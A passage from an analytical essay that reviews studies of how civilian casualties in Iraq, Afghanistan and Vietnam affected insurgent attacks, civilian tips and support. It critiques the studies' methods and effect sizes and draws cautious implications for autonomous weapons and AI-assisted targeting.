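The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. For an average district of 277,000 people, β implies that a Coalition incident with two deaths led to 0.015 extra attacks in the next week, or about one extra attack for every 67 such incidents. The matching estimate in the draft is 0.16 per death per 100,000 people, or 0.9 extra attacks after the same incident. The estimates from the two methods differ by a factor of about 60. The estimate from an earlier version, which Condra and colleagues quote, falls between them. The average district suffered about six attacks a week, so the true effect could be a 15 per cent rise or one too small for a commander to notice.

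| Estimate for an incident with two civilian casualties (Afghanistan) or deaths (Iraq) | Extra attacks | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, July 2010 text | 6 | six weeks |
| Afghanistan, October 2010 text | 1 | six weeks |
| Afghanistan, worked out from the October matching table | 0.2 to 0.6 | six weeks |
| Afghanistan, October regression, roadside bombs only | 0.2 | two months |
| Iraq, regression | 0.015 | one week |
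| Iraq, earlier version of the study | 0.2 | one week |
| Iraq, matching | 0.9 | one week |

### Short of fighters or short of secrecy

Why would Afghans respond over months and Iraqis over days? Condra and colleagues explain it with the simple model behind the invented example of 100 attacks earlier. In symbols,

*V* = *l*^a × *k*^b × (1 − *f* × *i*)

where *V* is the number of attacks, *l* is fighters, and *k* is organisational capital. The powers a and b set how much an increase in each adds. The counterinsurgent's force level relative to the population is *f*, and *i* is the share of useful information that civilians pass on. Both run from 0 to 1, so the last bracket is the fraction of planned attacks that go ahead.

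The formula gives the same pattern as that example. A larger *f* shrinks the last bracket, so new fighters add fewer attacks where troops are dense. A fall in *i* raises attacks in proportion to *f*, so lost tips add more attacks there.

Coalition forces were much denser in Iraq than ISAF was in Afghanistan. Condra and colleagues conclude that insurgents in Afghanistan faced a labour constraint, in which a shortage of willing fighters limited their attacks. Insurgents in Iraq had enough men but faced an information constraint, in which the risk that someone would report them limited their attacks. That risk was greater in cities, where more people could see them.

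The model is sensible, but the two wars are a weak test of it. The researchers added the model only in the October revision. In July they had attributed the contrast partly to the Afghan insurgency being centralised and the Iraqi one being split into competing groups. They knew both results before they wrote the model, and with only two wars that differ in several ways, other explanations would fit equally well. The model's prediction about fighters also concerns the number of extra attacks, not the percentage increase. In the formula, 10 per cent more fighters raises attacks by the same percentage whether troop density is high or low.

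The studies' results may also differ partly because the Iraqi study used weekly data and the Afghan one used two-week periods. When Condra and colleagues ran their Afghan models on Iraqi data in two-week periods, they found no effect of civilian deaths, though the weekly study had found one. The weekly study's own method still found the effect over two-week periods, but less precisely. The methods that found no information effect in Afghanistan therefore also missed one in Iraq, so Afghans may have withheld tips for a week or so without it showing in the results.

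Suppose the model is roughly right and an army bought autonomous weapons to replace patrols. Whether this would lower *f* depends on whether the machines can act on a tip as patrols do, for example by reaching a buried bomb before a convoy does. If they can, a few machines could make a thinly spread force behave like a dense one, and the army would then lose more when civilians withheld tips. If they can only strike, the army would look more like ISAF in rural Afghanistan, where mistakes seem to have hurt the force mainly by driving people to join the insurgents. Nobody has tested this extension of the model to autonomous weapons.

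### Whether chance decided who was hit

Both studies treat the number of civilians hit as largely a matter of chance once past fighting is taken into account.

The numbers give this some support. In Iraq, the correlation between the number of attacks in a district one week and the number the next week was 0.95. For civilians the Coalition killed, the correlation was only 0.04. In Afghanistan, the district, the month and recent violence together explained 63 per cent of the variation in attacks but only 3 per cent of the variation in ISAF casualties.

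But civilian deaths can be unpredictable without being random. An offensive can raise both civilian deaths and later fighting, and past attacks may not predict it. The ideal study would compare firefights of the same size and type, some of which happened to hit civilians. Condra and Shapiro say they would have controlled for the number of rounds fired if they had known it. They also lacked detailed data on where Coalition troops were.

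They did look for signs of this problem. Future killings did not predict current attacks, and the results held when they controlled for earlier trends and when they excluded Baghdad. In the draft, they also consider whether units in heavy vehicles, which may learn less from locals, both killed more civilians and attracted more attacks. If so, civilian deaths per attack should have been higher in crowded districts, where heavy weapons do more harm, but they were not.

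The researchers also tested whether killings were correlated with the part of the attack rate that their equation left unexplained, which would suggest a hidden common cause. They found no sign of this for killings by insurgents but some for killings by the Coalition (p of about 0.05 in the main model), though it weakened when they dropped 693 unusual district-weeks. In the draft they wrote that the finding about insurgents deserved somewhat more confidence than the finding about the Coalition, which is the one relevant to a counterinsurgent's own mistakes.

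The Afghan matching scored 0.746 on a scale where 0 means that the places compared were perfectly balanced and 1 means that they did not overlap at all. The Iraqi matching scored 0.419. Such scores tend to be high when researchers match on many things at once, but at 0.746 the Afghan places could well have differed in ways that nobody measured.

Harm to civilians probably caused some extra attacks in both wars. In Afghanistan, the estimated link between civilian harm and attacks was near zero for the period before the harm and positive afterwards. In Iraq, attacks rose or fell depending on who killed the civilians. An offensive missing from the data could explain one of these patterns, but not easily both. The size of the effect is much less certain.

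The result is harder to apply to autonomous weapons because the studies measured accidents scattered by chance. A program that mistakes a certain kind of tool for a rifle would repeat the mistake wherever people carried that tool. Villagers might accept one death as bad luck but react very differently to the third one like it. The studies' estimates could then be too low for autonomous weapons.

### Later evidence from Afghanistan

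A later working paper, *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing* by Wright, Condra and colleagues, found that Afghans gave security forces more intelligence after insurgents harmed civilians. It used newly declassified military records, including data on tips, and an instrumental variables design. The finding complicates the conclusion that information mattered little in Afghanistan.

In 2010 the researchers used the number of attacks to infer what civilians did with information. The new paper, which two of the original four researchers worked on, corrects that inference with tip data, a more direct measure. The correction can still be consistent with the labour constraint, because if ISAF was too thinly spread to act on most tips, people could have informed more without attacks falling much, as the model predicts.

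Neither 2010 study compares strikes that killed civilians with strikes that killed nobody, so some of the effect they attribute to civilian deaths could be a response to the fighting that caused those deaths. Lyall's study of air operations in Afghanistan does make that comparison.

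## Whether civilians stop cooperating after they are harmed

Researchers have obtained military records of tips from civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan. In Iraq, people gave slightly fewer useful tips in the week after the Coalition killed civilians, though the evidence for this was weaker in the published study than in the draft. The Afghan records cover only harm by insurgents. There is much less data on how many people joined an armed group because an army had harmed them.

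### When a community decides to inform

*Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) adapts a model of criminal street gangs to insurgency. Insurgents choose how much violence to attempt. At the same time, the government chooses how much to spend on services such as electricity and clean water, and how much effort to put into preventing attacks. The community then decides whether to tell the government what it knows. The community moves last because people can phone in a tip without preparation, whereas patrols, building projects and ambushes have to be prepared.

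The community informs when

*v* + *g* > *n*

where *v* is the insurgents' violence, *g* is the value of the government's services, and *n* is how strongly the community would otherwise prefer the insurgents to be in charge. Suppose *n* is 10 and the services are worth 3. The insurgents can then raise *v* to 7 before people would rather see the government win. Berman and colleagues call this limit the non-cooperation constraint.

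Only the community knows *n*. The other players know the range it falls in, so insurgents who become more violent know they are raising the risk that the community informs, but not how much violence would make it do so. If *n* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, and *v* and *g* add up to 10, there is an even chance that the community informs.

Shaver and Shapiro (2016) note in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* that, in this model, harm from government military force makes civilians less likely to inform. If mistaken strikes do harm worth 2 in the example, the insurgents' limit rises from 7 to 9, so they could treat civilians worse without them informing, even if nobody joined the insurgency.

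The model assumes that some civilians know what the insurgents are doing. In 2006 a Shia sheikh in the Iraqi city of Tal Afar said of the fighters to Sunni colleagues on the council, "Some of you know who they are." The model also assumes that the army can act on what civilians tell it. American forces in Iraq usually could, but Berman and colleagues contrast them with governments fighting insurgencies in rural Africa, which have much less force available.

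Berman and colleagues tested the model with data on reconstruction spending in Iraq and found that small projects reduced insurgent violence, especially from 2007 onwards. This supports the part of the model about services, but it doesn't show how civilians respond when an army harms them.

### Tips in Iraq

The Coalition opened a national tip line in January 2005, modelled on one the British Army had run in Northern Ireland. Iraqis also gave tips through dozens of local lines, by email, and in person to soldiers or police. Insurgents tried to jam the system, and according to an American military document, three out of four calls were harassment or death threats. Shaver and Shapiro therefore counted only the tips that Coalition and Iraqi staff classed as useful. In judging this, the staff sometimes drew on what soldiers found when they followed up a tip. The researchers used software to read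 the weekly numbers off graphs in declassified briefings.

Their data cover 13 of Iraq's 18 provinces for 60 weeks from June 2007. In that period, 99 per cent of the combat that the Coalition recorded took place in those provinces. They use the same method and the same source for civilian deaths as Condra and Shapiro's study of attacks.

People gave about 0.8 fewer useful tips the following week for each additional civilian the Coalition killed, and about 0.5 more for each additional civilian insurgents killed while attacking soldiers or officials. This difference helps rule out the explanation that killings simply kept people indoors, where they would see less to report, because tips should then have fallen whoever was responsible.

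Shaver and Shapiro expected civilians to react more strongly to harm by the Coalition than to harm by insurgents, because informing was dangerous. Insurgents at improvised checkpoints could look through a phone's call record, and an informer they caught would almost certainly face torture and death. Someone angry with the Coalition could safely withhold information. The estimated drop in tips after Coalition harm is about 60 per cent larger than the rise after insurgent harm, but this is weak evidence that the two effects really differ in size (p = 0.16).

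The study does better on the placebo test, where only one of twelve estimates linking this week's tips to next week's killings was significant, about what chance would produce. Controlling for past trends in fighting, deaths and tips, and for the size of the province, made both main estimates more than 30 per cent larger. Leaving out any single province changed the results little.

But half of Iraq's provinces had more than a million inhabitants, and Baghdad had seven million. If the Coalition killed a family in one town and tips rose in another for unrelated reasons, the provincial total would combine tips from both towns. Shaver and Shapiro acknowledge that comparing a place with its own past is more convincing when the place is small.

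The effects are also modest. A typical week of insurgent killings is predicted to produce two extra tips, which Shaver and Shapiro write is roughly 10 per cent of the weekly mean. But their table lists a mean of 212 useful tips per province and a median of 24, so two tips are about 1 per cent of the mean and 8 per cent of the median. The Coalition killed an average of 1.7 civilians per province each week, which implies 1.3 fewer tips, or about 0.6 per cent of the mean.

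Some tips matter far more than others. One reportedly led soldiers to more than 450 anti-tank mines, while another led them to two roadside bombs. An average can't show whether the people who stopped giving tips after a killing were the ones with the most valuable information.

The equation also assumes that tips recover as soon as killings return to their usual level, because it relates weekly changes in tips to weekly changes in killings. If a village stopped calling for six months, the estimate would leave out most of the lost tips. Shaver and Shapiro tried an average of deaths over the previous eight weeks, and the link weakened as they gave the older deaths more weight. This suggests that the reaction was brief, though a lasting drop in tips from a few villages could easily go unnoticed in a provincial total.

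The published version, Shaver and Shapiro (2021), reports smaller effects than the draft. Its baseline regression shows only 0.2 more tips for each civilian killed by insurgents. With weights, the same regression shows 0.24 more tips for each civilian killed by insurgents and 0.64 fewer for each one killed by the Coalition. The drop after Coalition killings is statistically significant only in the weighted regressions. If the weights are for population, as in the draft, the evidence for the drop depends heavily on the most populous provinces. That would fit Condra and Shapiro's finding that killings affected the number of attacks mainly in urban districts, but it would give less reason to expect the same drop in a thinly populated province.

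So the finding most relevant to a counterinsurgent's mistakes is again the less well supported of the two. It is still the most direct evidence for the claim that an army's mistakes make other civilians stop informing (1c), though it does not separate misidentification from collateral damage.

Fewer tips might also lead to more mistakes. Shaver and Shapiro suggest that tips could help soldiers operate more precisely and so kill fewer civilians, though their data can't test this. If an army sent autonomous weapons to places its informants had named, mistaken strikes could silence informants, and the resulting loss of information could lead to more mistaken strikes. How quickly this got worse would depend on how much the weapons relied on tips. Tips would matter more for a drone hunting a particular man, whom someone has to locate, than for one that attacks anything resembling a rocket launcher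 and needs only a rough idea of where to look.

### Tips in Afghanistan

Wright and colleagues had finer data for Afghanistan, with 97,006 intelligence tips from civilians between 2006 and 2014, sorted by week and district. The average district had about 64,000 people and produced one tip every two weeks.

The study looked at the week after insurgent attacks that injured or killed civilians, controlling for recent fighting and for lasting differences between districts. An increase of one standard deviation in such attacks was associated with 12 per cent more tips. That is about 0.18 extra tips per attack, or one for every five or six attacks. The paper's introduction describes the increase as fourfold, but its results do not support that figure.

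Civilians' response depended on whether they could tell who was to blame. Tips rose after insurgents harmed civilians with gunfire or roadside bombs, but Wright and colleagues found no discernible change after mortar and rocket attacks, where witnesses often can't see who fired. By the same logic, an army whose drone hit the wrong house might lose fewer tips if nobody knew whose drone it was. Civilians could hardly doubt this when only one side had armed drones, but they may be unsure in wars where both sides have them.

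Tips also helped the army find roadside bombs. When it received more tips about them in one week, it found and cleared more bombs the next. The text gives one extra bomb for every 12 tips, but the table's estimate of 0.041 bombs per tip implies one for every 24. Both figures probably understate the value of a tip because they leave out bombs found in the same week, and soldiers usually go and look as soon as they hear about a bomb.

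These numbers allow a rough check on whether lost tips could explain the extra attacks in Iraq. The 2016 estimate implies that a Coalition incident that killed two civilians led to about 1.5 fewer tips. If Iraqi tips were as useful as Afghan tips about bombs, and every bomb found prevented one attack, losing those tips would lead to about 0.06 extra attacks. Condra and Shapiro's estimates for such an incident ranged from 0.015 to 0.9. Lost tips could therefore account for all of the smallest estimate but only a small part of the largest, and the rest would need another cause, such as new recruits.

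Wright and colleagues could not run the corresponding test for harm by foreign or government forces because they could not get ISAF's data in enough detail, despite asking for several years. They partly filled the gap with a survey of 86,524 Afghans from 2013 and 2014. About 45 per cent of respondents said they would be very likely to report a roadside bomb. Other things being equal, the share was 9 percentage points lower among people who thought the government did too little to avoid harming civilians, and 11 points higher among those who thought the insurgents did too little.

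The survey provides no evidence that people punished the government more heavily than the insurgents. But respondents only said what they would do, and they gave opinions about carefulness rather than reporting harm they had experienced. Someone who dislikes the government for its corruption may also call it careless and refuse to help it.

*Violence and Civilian Loyalties* (Schutte 2017) examines violence by both sides in Afghanistan. Close to where and when it happened, indiscriminate violence had almost no effect on whether people collaborated with the other side. Over larger areas and longer periods, people clearly tended to turn towards the opponent of whoever had harmed them. Schutte takes this as evidence that indiscriminate violence alienates people instead of deterring them.

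The reaction is oddly weakest nearby, where anger ought to be strongest. Perhaps people next to a bombed house are too frightened or too closely watched to help anyone, while people further away have the same grievance and more freedom. According to Wright and colleagues, Schutte measured collaboration by the bombs people turned in. They also point out that his data were leaked and covered fewer years than theirs. His result supports the general direction of the other studies, but it is too indirect to show how much information a counterinsurgent would lose after a mistaken strike.

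### Harm and support in Pashtun villages

Asking Afghan villagers directly whether they support the Taliban is dangerous for everyone involved and unlikely to get honest answers, so Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) used endorsement experiments in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*. Every man in the survey gave his opinion of four reforms that both the Taliban and ISAF had publicly backed, such as building new prisons to relieve overcrowding. The survey randomly assigned each man to hear only the proposals, to hear that they came from the Taliban, or to hear that they came from foreign forces.

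The survey measured support for the Taliban by how much more men liked the prison plan when it carried the Taliban's name. An average of three other people were present at each interview, so it was important that the men didn't have to say which side they were on. Anyone who overheard an answer would learn only what the man thought about prisons.

In January and February 2011, interviewers spoke to 2,754 men in 204 villages, in five provinces drawn at random from the 13 with Pashtun majorities (Lyall, Imai and Blair, working paper, 2011). They also asked each man directly whether foreign forces or the Taliban had harmed him or his family in the past year. Harm included property damage as well as injury. Thirty-seven per cent said foreign forces had harmed them, and 33 per cent said the Taliban had.

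Men who reported harm by foreign forces (ISAF) supported ISAF much less and the Taliban much more. Men who reported harm by the Taliban supported the Taliban only slightly less, and their support for ISAF did not rise. Harm by ISAF moved men towards the Taliban by 0.42 standard deviations more than harm by the Taliban moved them towards ISAF (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.81). The effects were weaker for men who had only heard of harm in their area, though this difference might be due to chance.

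Lyall and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to intergroup bias, people's tendency to excuse their own group and condemn outsiders for the same act. A villager assumes the Taliban had no choice when they blow up his wall, but if foreigners do it, he takes it as confirmation of what he already thought of them. If this is right, a foreign army would lose more civilian cooperation after a mistaken strike than a local one would, whatever weapon it used.

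Although each man heard a randomly chosen version of the question, who suffered harm was not random. A man who already favoured the Taliban might be quicker to remember damage done by foreigners, or to blame foreigners for damage the Taliban had done. Some evidence suggests this happened. ISAF's records attributed 89 per cent of the incidents that killed or wounded civilians in 2010 to the Taliban, while the men in the survey divided the harm almost evenly. Property damage explains some of the gap, because ISAF did not record it systematically. But when the researchers compared attitudes with military records of nearby attacks and civilian casualties, they found no consistent link.

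Harm by ISAF had little effect on Taliban support in tribes that had publicly sided with the Taliban, but it raised support a great deal in other Pashtun tribes. The gap between the two groups was 0.61 standard deviations. This pattern would fit with harm moving uncommitted people toward the Taliban, but it could also reflect biased reporting if opinions varied more within the uncommitted tribes.

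The safest reading is that men who believed foreigners had harmed them were much more favourable to the Taliban, and that some of this difference was probably a reaction to real harm. Who villagers believe harmed them may matter more to the army than who actually did, because a village that wrongly blames a drone for a Taliban mortar round will be just as angry.

### From resentment to joining

Civilians can like an army less without refusing to help it, and can refuse to help it without fighting it. Pashtun men did not come to like ISAF more after the Taliban harmed them, yet people across Afghanistan gave more tips after insurgent attacks hurt civilians. Both findings can be true, because a shopkeeper who detests foreign soldiers may still call them to get rid of a man burying bombs outside his shop.

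Lyall, Blair and Imai (2014) wrote in a summary of their work that civilians' attitudes were an important predictor of later insurgent attacks. But Wright and colleagues cite a further study of the same 204 villages, by Hirose, Imai and Lyall, which found more attacks in the places friendlier to international forces, presumably because insurgents were targeting the other side's supporters. A village that turned against ISAF after a mistaken strike might therefore see fewer attacks. In that case, a commander who judged the damage by counting attacks there would underestimate it.

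Berman and colleagues' model can't explain recruitment, because it treats the insurgents as a single actor and leaves out the individual's decision to join. Joining is also much riskier than staying silent, so a mistaken strike could easily stop a hundred people from calling the tip line without leading anyone to join the insurgents.

To measure directly how civilian harm affects recruitment, researchers would need to know how many fighters and how many non-fighters had lost relatives to an army. Interviews with captured fighters cover only the first group. If 30 out of 100 captured men had lost a relative in a strike, but so had 30 out of 100 of their neighbours who stayed at home, the interviews would be weak evidence that such losses lead men to join.

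Even if a death makes each of the victim's relatives much more likely to join the insurgents, it might produce few fighters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dead farmer leaves ten close male relatives, each with a 1 per cent chance of joining in the next year. If his death triples that chance, the insurgents gain 0.2 extra recruits on average. McChrystal's figure of ten new enemies per death would require all ten relatives to join because of the death, unless "enemies" includes people who merely stop helping the counterinsurgent.

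Most studies measure something easier than enlistment. Condra and colleagues inferred recruitment from a slow rise in roadside bombs. *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?* (Lyall, Zhou and Imai, 2020) reports a randomised trial of job training and cash payments among 2,597 at-risk young people in Afghanistan, the sort of people insurgents might hope to recruit. The trial studied how this aid affected support for the combatants, not enlistment.

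Individual cases show that wrongful targeting can create a fighter, but not how often it does. War on the Rocks published an account of an Afghan elder who had been a famous commander against the Soviets and at first strongly favoured the American presence. US forces hunted him after a personal rival gave them false information, and he began a deadly insurrection in his district.

He was himself the mistaken target, not someone who had lost a relative in a strike. He also had followers he could bring with him, so this one error may have made the Americans far more than ten enemies. The error began with a tip. Better sensors would not have prevented it, because he was the man the Americans meant to find, and an autonomous weapon working from the same list would have targeted him too.

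## Whether the deaths or the bombing itself provoke the response

A mistaken strike on a village kills the wrong person, and it also frightens the neighbours with its noise, as an accurate strike would. How much a more accurate weapon helps the army depends on whether the mistaken death or the bombing itself provokes more of the attacks that follow.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every strike provokes 0.1 extra attacks whoever it kills, and each mistaken death provokes one more. An army that carries out 100 strikes and kills five people by mistake then faces 15 extra attacks. Weapons that cut the mistaken deaths to two would reduce that only to 12. If the army also increased its strikes to 400, as in the earlier example, and killed eight people by mistake, it would face 48. If only mistaken deaths provoked attacks, the three totals would be five, two and eight.

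Accuracy could matter even if strikes angered no one. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, describe how indiscriminate violence, which targets places or groups instead of individual suspects, changes the incentive to join an insurgency. If a villager who stays at home has a 5 per cent chance of dying in a raid this year and a fighter has a 6 per cent chance, joining adds little danger, and the insurgents may offer some protection. If raids killed only fighters, joining would be far more dangerous than staying at home. A weapon that often mistook farmers for fighters would weaken this deterrent much as bombing whole villages does, even though it was designed to target individuals.

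### A rounding rule in Vietnam

The best evidence on bombing comes from South Vietnam, where the United States supported the government against the communist insurgents of the Viet Cong and dropped about 500 pounds of explosives per inhabitant. The Americans used a computer program to rate the security of each hamlet. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2017) used a rounding rule in that program to estimate the bombing's effects.

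American district advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about each hamlet, some monthly and some quarterly. The program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it started with equal odds that the hamlet belonged to each of five classes, from very secure to very insecure, and updated those odds with each answer. It converted the final odds into a score from 1 (least secure) to 5 (most secure) and rounded it to a whole number. Then it combined the rounded scores, two or three at a time, into a single grade from A to E.

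Dell and Querubin give a simplified example with only two scores. A hamlet with 4.7 and 4.49 gets a 5 and a 4 after rounding, and the program rounds their average down to 4, which is a B. A hamlet with 4.7 and 4.5, just a hundredth of a point higher on one score, gets two 5s, which is an A.

The computer never printed or saved the exact scores, so planners saw only the rounded results. Dell and Querubin reconstructed the exact scores from the advisers' answers and from tables of probabilities. The answers survived on tapes subpoenaed in a lawsuit involving IBM, and the tables were in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington.

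Air planners considered a hamlet's letter grade when they allocated bombing missions in advance. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to real-time intelligence, so the grade could affect which hamlets were bombed. In the quarter after a rating, the share of months with air or artillery fire near people's homes was 5.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a cut-off than in those just above it. The average share was 28 per cent.

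This regression discontinuity also serves as an instrument for bombing, and it passes the obvious checks. Hamlets on either side of the cut-offs had similar levels of bombing, insurgent activity and public services beforehand. In 1969, when the program was being tested and nobody circulated the grades, falling below a cut-off made no difference to later bombing. Ground operations, naval attacks and aid teams did not change at the cut-offs in the quarter after grading, which suggests that the grades affected hamlets through air strikes and perhaps artillery.

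### What the bombing did to the hamlets

Dell and Querubin's best-known result, that average bombing raised the chance of an active guerrilla squad in the village by 27 percentage points, is extrapolated from a much smaller difference between near-identical hamlets. Over the rest of the American war, the share of months in which hamlets came under fire was 4.4 percentage points higher for those just below a cut-off than for those just above it. Their estimates imply that the hamlets just below were about 4.5 points more likely to have a squad, or roughly one point for each extra point of bombing. The average hamlet came under fire in 26 per cent of months, and multiplying that ratio by 26 gives 27 points.

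The same calculation produces the other effects below. The figure for bases is worked out from their estimate.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Village guerrilla squad active | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a month | 16% | +9 |
| Viet Cong political branch active | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong base nearby | 22% | +30 |
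| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Participation in noncommunist civic groups | 29% | −13 |

The averages describe hamlets as they were, with the bombing. The first row therefore means that the average chance of a squad would have been about 11 per cent without bombing, not that bombing raised it from 38 per cent to 65.

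The same subtraction gives the odd result that, without bombing, no village would have had an active political branch and minus 8 per cent would have had a base nearby. The calculation assumes that each extra month of bombing does the same damage as the last, which can't be right all the way down to zero. The estimates are also imprecise, and their direction is much more certain than their size. The 95 per cent confidence interval for guerrilla squads runs from about 5 to 49 points, while the results for attacks and civic groups fall just short of the usual standard of significance (p of about 0.07 and 0.06).

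The guerrilla squads are the most informative outcome because their members were local. If bombing had only drawn roaming units into the area, the number of village squads need not have changed. In separate opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people below the cut-offs also perceived more Viet Cong terrorism and thought the police less effective against the insurgents.

The results go against most of what supporters of the bombing had expected. General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam, hoped the bombing would separate the Viet Cong from the peasants who supported them, partly by driving people into towns and refugee camps. Dell and Querubin found at most limited movement out of the bombed hamlets. Others expected the bombing to frighten neighbouring villages into turning against the insurgents. If anything, neighbours within ten kilometres shifted the same way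 as the bombed hamlets, though most of these effects were too small to detect. This is evidence against the claim that strikes frighten more people out of helping insurgents than they anger into helping them (3b), at least in a country where nearly everyone had some chance of coming under fire.

### What people in the bombed hamlets reacted to

The Vietnamese data do not record how many civilians each strike killed, so they give only hints about whether a raid that killed nobody would have had the same effect.

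Researchers at RAND, a think tank that worked for the US military, interviewed 2,400 Viet Cong prisoners and defectors between 1964 and 1968. One analysis compared volunteers with men whom the Viet Cong had forced to serve. The conscripts partly stand in for people who would not have joined by choice, whom interviews with captured fighters usually leave out. Volunteers were more likely to report grievances against the government, and common ones included a false accusation or the killing or rape of a relative by government forces. Both resemble misidentification more than the disturbance of nearby bombing. But volunteers also reported more economic hardship, and they had an incentive to give a good reason for joining.

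Other effects of the bombing did not depend on anyone dying. Village chiefs visited all their neighbourhoods less often, committee posts stayed empty, and children lost access to schools. Truong Nhu Tang, a senior Viet Cong leader, wrote in a memoir that school closures in 1971 helped recruitment. A bomb that killed only guerrillas could still close a school by making the road too dangerous for the teacher.

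Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets along the boundary between two military regions. In one, the US Marine Corps placed small units in villages, limited its firepower and supported schools and clinics. In the other, the US Army relied on large raids and heavy fire. The Viet Cong attacked hamlets less in the marines' region, and people there were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans. Foreign soldiers were present in both regions, so resentment of a foreign army can't by itself explain the difference. But the marines used less firepower, opened more clinics and presumably killed fewer people by accident, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. It also covers only 302 hamlets.

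Finally, the cut-offs affected only raids that planners were unsure about. Planners with good intelligence about a Viet Cong headquarters would have bombed it whatever its grade, so such raids do not affect the estimates. The results therefore apply to poorly informed bombing with inaccurate bombs. Half the bombs dropped by the F-105, a common bomber of the time, landed more than 447 feet from the target, far enough to hit the wrong house and often the wrong end of the village. An autonomous weapon would probably hit what it aimed at, and its mistakes would come from aiming at the wrong target.

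### The scoring loop

The extra bombing persisted, even though a hamlet that missed an A by a hundredth of a point should have had a good chance of getting one at the next rating, when advisers answered the questions again. The difference was 5.4 percentage points in the first quarter and averaged 4.4 points over the whole period until the Americans withdrew.

Dell and Querubin explain this as a feedback loop. A hamlet just below the line received more strikes. More Viet Cong then became active there, and the advisers reported the activity. The hamlet's next grade was worse, so planners sent more strikes, which worsened the following grade.

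The grade measured how insecure a hamlet was. Planners treated a bad grade as a reason to bomb, although it was partly a result of their earlier bombing. This cycle could continue even if the advisers reported accurately and the program added up their answers correctly.

The program was a distant precursor of AI-assisted targeting. It rated places rather than individual targets, and people planned every raid. A modern system could create the same feedback loop if it treated recent attacks in a district as evidence that the people it detected there were hostile. The loop would also run much faster, because an autonomous weapon might update its estimate within hours, whereas planners in Vietnam had about three months between ratings to ask why the bombed hamlets kept getting worse.

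Accuracy statistics would be a poor warning that strikes were driving men into the insurgency. As insurgents became a larger share of the population, a smaller share of strikes would hit the wrong person, so the weapon would appear to be improving while the army was losing the district. To detect the problem, the army would need to compare places it had struck with similar places it had left alone, which means deliberately not striking some places the system rated as dangerous.

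### An earlier study of the same bombing

Kocher and colleagues had already studied data on more than 10,000 Vietnamese hamlets from the second half of 1969. They recorded whether aircraft bombed within two kilometres of a hamlet in September, and who controlled it in July and December. The control scale ran from 1 (fully government) to 5 (fully insurgent).

Simple comparisons suggested that bombing helped the Viet Cong, but the Air Force may have bombed the places where they were strongest, which would have stayed in insurgent hands anyway. Of the hamlets that the insurgents fully controlled in July, 74 per cent of those bombed in September were still under full insurgent control in December, against 51 per cent of those not bombed in September. Hamlets under full insurgent control also received about ten times as much bombing as those under full government control.

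To deal with this, Kocher and colleagues used a hamlet's control in July and August as instruments for bombing in September. This method requires that, after adjusting for control in September, the hamlet's control in July and August affected its control in December only through the September bombing.

Dell and Querubin object that this is unlikely to hold. Two hamlets might both be contested in September, though the Viet Cong held one in July and the government held the other. The first probably has more families with sons in the insurgency, more hidden weapons and more officials who remember threats. It is more likely to be back under Viet Cong control by December even if it is not bombed. A five-point rating in September is too crude to capture all these differences.

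Kocher and colleagues ran a standard test of their instruments and found no problem. But the test mainly checks whether the July and August instruments produce the same estimate, which they would tend to do even if both had the same flaw.

Their estimates are also suspiciously large. They estimate that one raid moves a hamlet about 1.4 points towards the Viet Cong on a scale where the largest possible move is four, so three raids would push even the safest hamlet past the end of the scale. When they replaced the number of raids with whether a hamlet was bombed at all, the estimated effect was 9.2 points.

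Kocher and colleagues' other method is more believable. They matched bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that had similar populations, wealth, terrain and earlier control, both in the hamlet and in the surrounding district. Bombing made a contested hamlet about nine percentage points more likely to be under insurgent control by December. Their main concern is that the matching leaves out ground fighting. Still, an effect of nine points is possible, and it agrees in direction with the rounding study, which has a much better design and mostly uses later bombing.

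The two studies are not fully independent because both use the American advisers' ratings. If advisers tended to give bombed hamlets worse ratings than they deserved, both studies would exaggerate the damage. Dell and Querubin also use opinion surveys and military records, which makes this bias a less likely explanation for their results. Kocher and colleagues point out that advisers had little reason to make their own side's bombing look bad.

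### Flights that dropped nothing

Jason Lyall, who led the survey of Pashtun villages, came closer to separating the effect of the deaths from that of the bombing. He studied nearly 23,000 US air operations in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2011. Some were air strikes, and others were shows of force, in which aircraft flew over a place to intimidate people but dropped nothing.

*The Psychology of Aerial Bombardment*, which summarises the work, reports that the Taliban attacked significantly more often around villages that aircraft had struck than around villages that aircraft had not struck. The increase lasted at least 120 days and was about as large after shows of force as after strikes that harmed civilians. If civilian deaths were the main cause, flights that killed nobody should have had much less effect.

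Lyall argues that the Taliban retaliate to protect their reputation. Villagers can see that insurgents can do little against a jet, and those who conclude that the Taliban are finished may stop feeding them or start phoning the army. The Taliban therefore attack a patrol or a police post soon after an airstrike to show that they can still fight. They have this reason to retaliate whether the strike killed insurgents, civilians or nobody.

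The shows of force make this a clever test because they involve neither civilian deaths nor insurgent losses. But other explanations also fit the results. Aircraft often fly over a place because soldiers on the ground there have asked for help. If the soldiers are still nearby a week later, the Taliban have a target, and there will be more attacks than in a similar village without soldiers. Matching villages on their past violence would not fully correct for this.

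Similar totals can also have different causes. Suppose a flight that drops nothing leads to two extra attacks. A strike leads to the same two, plus two more from bereaved relatives, minus two because it killed the local bomb-maker. Both end with two extra attacks, so the civilian deaths appear to have no effect. A mistaken strike kills no bomb-maker, so in this example it would lead to four extra attacks, and Lyall's comparison would understate the response to it. *Changing the Course of War through Targeted Aerial Strikes* (2023), which looks at Afghanistan in 2008–09, makes the related point that an air campaign can change insurgents' ability to hit back as well as their decision to do so.

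Even so, the result is hard to explain if only wrongful deaths provoke attacks, and it strengthens the suspicion that some of the rise Condra and colleagues found was a response to the fighting itself.

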